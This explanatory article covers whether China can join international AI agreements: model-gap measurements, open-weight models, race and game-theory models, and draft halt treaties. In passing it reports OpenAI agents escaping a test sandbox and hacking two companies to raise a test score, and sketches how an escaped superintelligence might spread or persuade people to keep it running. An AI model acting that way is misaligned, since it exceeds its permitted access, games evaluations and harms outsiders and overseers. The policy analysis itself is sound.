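# China and international AI governance: can agreements include it, and why has its regulatory example not persuaded Americans?

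## What is the China question in AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and company practices that guide how artificial intelligence is developed and used. The China question is whether an international agreement on dangerous AI can include China, and whether China's domestic AI rules can serve as an example for the United States.

Both questions arise in response to the race argument, which holds that regulating AI in the United States would give China the technological lead. One reply is that an agreement would hold Chinese developers to the same limits as American ones. Another is that China already regulates its AI companies more closely than the United States regulates its own, and if those companies have kept up, regulation may set a country back less than proponents of the race argument assume. A person can accept one reply and reject the other. For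 example, someone who expects Beijing to cheat on any treaty may still think one of its safety procedures is worth copying.

In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 exchange among China specialists, one contributor made a modest case for learning from China. Beijing has issued dozens of binding and nonbinding documents on generative AI, so other governments can see which measures work, even where their goals differ from China's. The contributor also noted that China's rules extend the country's older internet framework, which is used for political repression as well as to control real social problems.

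### The basic terms

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The gravest worry about these models is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One route to it is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Another is misuse, such as a group using a model to help make a biological weapon. People who fear loss of control usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term can be ambiguous in American documents because since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for AI in general.

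Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes well over 10²⁵ FLOP, which is practical only with thousands of specialised chips. In this debate, export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. The US government introduced them in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened them since.

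The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot undo the release. A closed model stays on its company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

### Where the two countries stand

The strongest models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States.

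Analysts usually measure China's distance from that frontier as the time since an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka notes that American companies may have passed 337 sooner with models they kept private. The gap might also be smaller than 93 days, because the comparison leaves out any closed Chinese models, which might score higher.

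Earlier measurements mostly gave longer gaps. Several come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes DeepSeek's own, more favourable estimate.

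| Period | Model | Distance behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months, by DeepSeek's estimate | Council on Foreign Relations |
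| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. On CAISI's own software-engineering test, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Percentage gaps can also mislead, because strong models score close together near the top of an easy test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 21.4% on a test of building working software attacks, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

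Observers disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis suggested that the gap might be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. Release dates also add noise. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that the model ranked behind only one American model on a related index when it appeared on 23 October. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and had grown to 93 a month later, simply because time had passed. These figures support little more than an estimated lead of three to eight months, and they do not settle whether it is shrinking.

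The American advantage is clearer in chips. ChinaFile's editors call the US lead in models narrow but write that US companies still dominate advanced AI chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Epoch AI's research, summarised in October in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026), found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain. It also found trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. This is evidence that buyers in China are getting around the export controls and that they badly want the restricted chips.

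China is building its own industry. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, reports that by September 2026 the country's most valuable listed company was CXMT, a memory chip maker. The city of Hefei alone owns 36.8% of CXMT.

### China's strength in open-weight models

Jernite and colleagues found that six organisations in the United States and twelve in China had trained a model of at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026. Two of the American organisations had released open weights, while all twelve Chinese ones had released at least one such model openly. Jernite and colleagues link the difference to industry structure, since a few very rich firms dominate in the United States, while Chinese developers are more numerous, have less capital and share more of their methods. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's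 December count, about three months further behind than Kimi.

This matters for any agreement on dangerous AI, since a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Safeguards built into a model are also unreliable once it has been copied. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in building software exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), and the model never refused. Even when a model does refuse, a user who runs it on private machines can remove the refusals.

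On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Their inquiry began in April and examined where the models come from, how their makers trained them, and whether American firms have a decent alternative (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The investigators took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These firms used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

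The chairs accept that companies have sound commercial reasons to use Chinese models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has nothing competitive at the price. They compare the models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. In the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee argue that AI models will be harder to remove, since a firm can download one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Smalley counts twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. Congress was already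 advancing legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The chairs claim that much of the apparent progress of China's developers rests on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Chinese firms allegedly collected these outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Jernite and colleagues doubt that distillation explains much of the progress, because American companies' own figures show that DeepSeek had only modest access to the models it supposedly copied. (Jernite works at Hugging Face, which hosts open models.) Both sides could be right about the facts they cite, since Chinese firms could have used fraudulent accounts without getting most of their models' ability that way.

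The chairs also write that nobody can now assume China is safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. The two estimates differ by a month or two, but under either one, the public can download a dangerous capability within about half a year after it first appears in a closed model.

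### Who does what in each government

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. It runs filing, in which a provider registers an algorithm or AI service and submits safety documents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and guides technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees its ethics. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side at the only round of official AI talks with the Biden administration, in Geneva in 2024. One ChinaFile contributor complained that it sent diplomats instead of technical experts.

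The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is meant to supply some of that expertise. It dates from February 2025 and links universities, laboratories and state-backed research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it has no power over companies. Authority rests with the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet. Jernite and colleagues explain that national five-year plans bind every level of government and that a local rule is invalid if it contradicts a national one.

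The United States has no equivalent of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The federal government has mostly relied on existing law, lawsuits and voluntary arrangements, while states pass their own AI laws. The Treasury is prominent in dealings with China because its secretary, Scott Bessent, announced during the May 2026 summit in Beijing that the two countries would start talking about AI. He described the aim as keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which is a narrower purpose than preventing loss of control.

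The Commerce Department administers export controls and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations, including Zhipu, that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. CAISI, part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests both American and Chinese models but does not license anyone. In November 2025 it reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

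### Kinds of commitment

Whether China would agree depends largely on the kind of agreement. A treaty binds states under international law. In the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and arms treaties usually provide for verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. A political commitment has no legal force. Leaders can make one quickly in a joint statement, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. The United States and China already have one that touches on AI. In Lima in late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

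An incident channel is a direct line that one government can use to warn the other of a serious AI accident or misuse. The precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a line can lower the chance that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

Unofficial talks between experts do not bind any government, but they let scientists and former officials try out ideas that diplomats cannot yet discuss. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together at a public meeting to discuss the existential threat from AI. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* treated the meeting as a break with both parties. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the meeting that the rivalry between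 the two countries was real but that they should still set aside "safe zones" for work on AI safety.

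## Why would reducing existential risk need China's agreement?

The case for an agreement with China starts from loss of control, because no border would contain a superintelligence that escaped its makers. It has four steps:

1. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, whichever country built it.
2. More than one country could build it.
3. A country that holds back alone leaves the danger in place and may lose its lead.
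4. Restraint therefore has to be joint, and it has to include China, the closest competitor to the United States.

### The evidence for each step

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why an escaped AI system would be a problem for everyone. The system could spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems, or persuade people to leave it running. It could do great harm even without hating anyone, by taking resources that people depend on.

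On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident is good evidence that a developer's mistake can hurt outsiders, but much weaker evidence about extinction risk, because the agents were far from superintelligent and did little economic damage.

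The American lead in AI is probably between three and eight months, so more than one country could build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They add that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would also fail, probably within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. They consider China's agreement necessary but not sufficient, although they expect the two powers together could win over or suppress nearly everyone else.

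China's agreement may not be needed if Chinese developers follow the American frontier instead of advancing independently. In that case, American companies could slow the whole field by slowing down together, and keep their lead. The essay *America First* raises this possibility as speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public. Nobody seems to have measured this well yet, though Jernite and colleagues' doubts about distillation suggest the dependence may be modest.

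In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories want those tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

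People inside Chinese companies describe the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic law because harms cross borders and competition between states leads governments to neglect safety. For the same reasons, few advocates of a pause want one country to pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

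### A worked example

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing, and let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and the table gives illustrative values for the other outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | Value | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10(1 − p) | 9 | 5 |
| Both countries race | 5(1 − p) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
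| It restrains while the other races | 1(1 − p) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other restrains itself, racing yields 9 instead of 6, and if the other races, it yields 4.5 instead of 0.9. Both countries therefore race and get 4.5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises cannot solve it because each side gains by breaking them. A penalty that took more than 3 from a country that raced alone would make restraint the better response to restraint.

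When p is above 0.4, 10(1 − p) is less than 6, so neither country wants to race if the other restrains itself. They are then in an assurance game, in which each prefers to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the other will too. At p = 0.5, a country that restrains itself gains 1 compared with racing if the other does the same, but loses 2 if the other races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the other restrains itself is above 2/3. In general that chance must exceed 2(1 − p)/(3p), so the more dangerous both sides think a race is, the less they need to trust each other. At p = 0.8, the chance need only exceed 1/6.

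Disagreement about the danger can be as damaging as distrust. Suppose one government believes p is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.6. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this and expects a payoff of 2 from racing and 0.4 from restraint, so it races too, even though it thinks a race will probably end in disaster. An American government fully convinced of the danger would still have reason to race if Beijing was not convinced, and the reverse is also true.

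The example simplifies by treating each country as a single decision-maker, giving both the same payoffs, letting them choose only once, and assuming that racing is equally dangerous whether one side does it or both do. Its most questionable assumption is that catastrophe is worth 0, only slightly worse than falling behind. If extinction were worth −30, the switch to an assurance game would come at p = 0.1. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10 percent, so two people who agree on that figure could still disagree about which game the countries are in if they assign extinction different payoffs.

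Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a more realistic setting, where two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Both firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what is safe. If that risk is low, they race forever. If it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can last, and if it is high, only pacing can. The result for high risk is more hopeful than that of the worked example, where mutual racing stays stable at any p below 1.

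*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence on trust. The best predictor of whether a player took the unsafe option was whether the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, apparently to catch up. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and governments may behave differently from the players. Still, the findings give some reason to worry about the country in second place as well as the leader.

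### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, predates the current rivalry. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

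A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill decides the race, and when it is low, a team can win by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. The next table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in a race with μ = 2 and maximum enmity.

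| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, letting teams know each other's capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has a reason to skimp on safety. Halving the enmity in the two-team race cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's.

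There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

The parties to an agreement need to know each other's position in the race, although such knowledge may speed up a race that nobody is trying to stop. This model does not justify secrecy between the United States and China, because its teams make one choice and cannot strike a deal. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can respond to each other over time, and find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

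The number of competitors is also unclear, because two governments may negotiate but many more companies are competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce the number of competitors only if each government could make its own companies comply.

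### Slowing down within a lead

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. A country that is ahead can therefore exercise some caution without anyone's agreement, and the most prominent alternative to joint restraint relies on this.

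In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July escape had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might attempt. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger, and that American companies could get this time without giving up the country's lead.

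The measured lead of three to eight months looks too short for that. If the United States is eight months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 16 months, and American progress is then eight months behind where it would have been. A smaller slowdown could last longer, but the total delay would still equal the original lead. A year or two is longer than that lead, so the plan works only if something also slows China or widens the gap. Export controls, which Amodei supports, are therefore an essential part of the plan.

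Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a stronger version of this criticism for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He also doubts that Amodei's specific measures would gain much time. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are median forecasts from a single model, and the group describes them as highly uncertain.

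Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. Both support slowing down and seeking coordination with China. They differ mainly on how many years of safety work remain, which nobody can currently estimate with much confidence.

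Others object that Amodei would slow down too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins. On this view, even a short delay is a concession, because China has offered nothing in return.

### Denying China chips

If China could not build superintelligence, the United States would not need its agreement. The obvious way to prevent China from building it is to restrict its access to compute, because the American advantage is clearest in chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies held a large lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid wasting it. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to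 stop selling China these chips and tools, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

Chip export controls may be the best available way to lengthen the US lead over China, which would leave more room for caution, but they are a poor permanent substitute for an agreement. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a developer with fewer chips will still reach it, but later. Smuggling and China's growing chip industry weaken the controls further. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also questions the reasoning behind the controls, which it traces partly to the belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything.

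Denying China chips may also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a policy that increased both the lead and the enmity by half would leave the leader no safer.

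Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would instead use the controls to bargain. They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development in order to win limits that bind both countries. This works only if Beijing believes that the pressure will ease if it agrees, and it has no reason to believe that if US policy is to stay ahead indefinitely.

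### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another substitute in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and then, if necessary, by physical attacks on data centres. Fear of sabotage would keep each side from trying, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. The advantage is that neither government has to trust the other or sign anything. In the worked example, the threat lowers the value of racing alone, as a treaty penalty would.

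Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be believable. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to take that risk. They do think a government might act if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, citing the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. But a threat that becomes believable only then comes very late, and carrying it out could start a war.

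Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is building. Observers can count missiles, but AI capabilities are hard to measure and easy to hide, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Avoiding those errors would take agreed limits and some way to check them, so stable deterrence would start to resemble an agreement.

### Winning first

The last alternative is to accept the race and win it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump the day after his 2025 inauguration that America "must win the AI war". The article also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global domination the greatest single risk of AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme modelled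 on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

This position is worth taking seriously because, if superintelligence gives its owner lasting power over everyone else, it matters greatly whether that owner is a democracy. A secret Chinese programme could defeat any agreement the United States kept, and the loss might be irreversible. If the chance of losing control is also small, racing is the better choice, as in the worked example at low values of p.

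Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose a race, that the race might provoke a war, and that the winner might be unable to control what it has built, in which case it would not matter who came first. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that nobody has shown how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, there would be little reason to assume the United States still controlled it.

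Winning first therefore makes the most sense if AI will be both powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries and fairly easy to control. That combination is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Engineers have not shown that they can reliably control even current models.

### Is extinction risk too speculative?

Some critics reject the premise. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Other sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the world, which would slow any explosion in capabilities. A treaty with China, however, would have definite drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets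 through inspections and open some new paths to authoritarian control.

The probability estimates in this debate are also uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The worry is therefore common among specialists, but their answers do not establish the probability, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. A sceptic can fairly object that if extinction counts as bad enough, even a tiny probability of it will justify almost any policy.

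Rendall and colleagues answer that threats that are hard to conceive of, such as viruses before modern medicine, are not necessarily improbable. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it does not settle how much a government should give up to reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, because regulators in the nuclear industry and other fields impose strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

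Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to support a decades-long halt, but could still favour a narrower agreement. Cyberattacks and engineered pathogens also cross borders, and a channel for communicating about incidents would be useful in a serious AI accident that didn't threaten human extinction.

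## What agreements have been proposed?

Proposals that include China range from a decades-long halt to frontier AI to a channel for reporting accidents. They differ in what they forbid, who would decide, what China would gain or lose, and how they treat countries that don't join.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The most demanding detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues wrote it in November 2025 as a treaty text of fifteen articles. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or do anything that brings it materially closer. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the limits apply to compute and chips:

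| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping a chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, or two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

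The ban would stop all frontier training. Its compute limit is less than a tenth of what a frontier model takes to train today, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the limit. People could keep using existing models. Further training of these models would have a lower limit because governments cannot recall open-weight models but can try to prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

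Limits on compute alone would not work for long, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After four years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 81, and 16 unmonitored chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips and ways to make them. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

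An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Its decisions would need both countries' consent, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and approve them in writing. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the Council's approval. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice, would also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own intelligence effort.

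China would have to give up its developers' next frontier models and admit American inspectors to its data centres. The restrictions on chip research would probably hurt China more than the United States, because they could keep it in second place. It could import chipmaking equipment only with American consent. In return, China would have an equal vote, and American developers could not extend their lead by training larger models. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so monitoring would in effect replace much of the US export controls on chips. To try to avoid a dispute over Taiwan, where TSMC is based, the draft would let Taiwan declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

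Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement, and even sales of ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation. MIRI's essay on countries that stay out adds inducements to join, including access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses and help with costs for poorer countries. Members could also ban imports of AI services from outside, and researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. MIRI expects outsiders' chips to wear out or become obsolete. If the agreement included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders could hardly replace those chips with state-of-the-art ones.

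If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, members could launch cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, carry out military strikes. They could use the same measures against a member that cheated. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. These terms might restrain a small country, but enforcing them against the United States or China would raise the same doubts as deterrence by sabotage.

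Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe six stages, as one possible path and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
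3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members use the halt, which might last decades, to work on making superintelligence safe and preparing society for it.
6. They apply the solutions and build superintelligence.

On the day the agreement took effect, governments would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, then move to those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty text allows 120 days to bring every covered cluster into monitored facilities, but an appendix gives an estimate of up to two years for the smallest.

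Scher and colleagues thought members could limit training and leave most use of existing models alone, because those models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that AI able to automate a substantial part of AI research would require controls on use too. Their assumption about existing models has weakened since 2025. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up the development of its successors, an agreement signed now might need more intrusive rules than they drafted.

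### A version with majority voting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the same limits on compute and chip clusters. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the treaty, and its council would work quite differently.

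| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Most decisions | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Challenge inspections | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Approved if the agency does not reply or extend its review within 30 days |
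| Information on declared training runs | Shared with the United States and China | Kept by the agency unless it finds a violation |

Under majority voting, no country could block an inspection of its own data centres. But China would lose its veto on a council where the United States, Britain and France hold three of the five permanent seats. The United States could also be outvoted. A two-member council is probably easier for China and the United States to accept, but it gives other countries less reason to see the agreement as fair.

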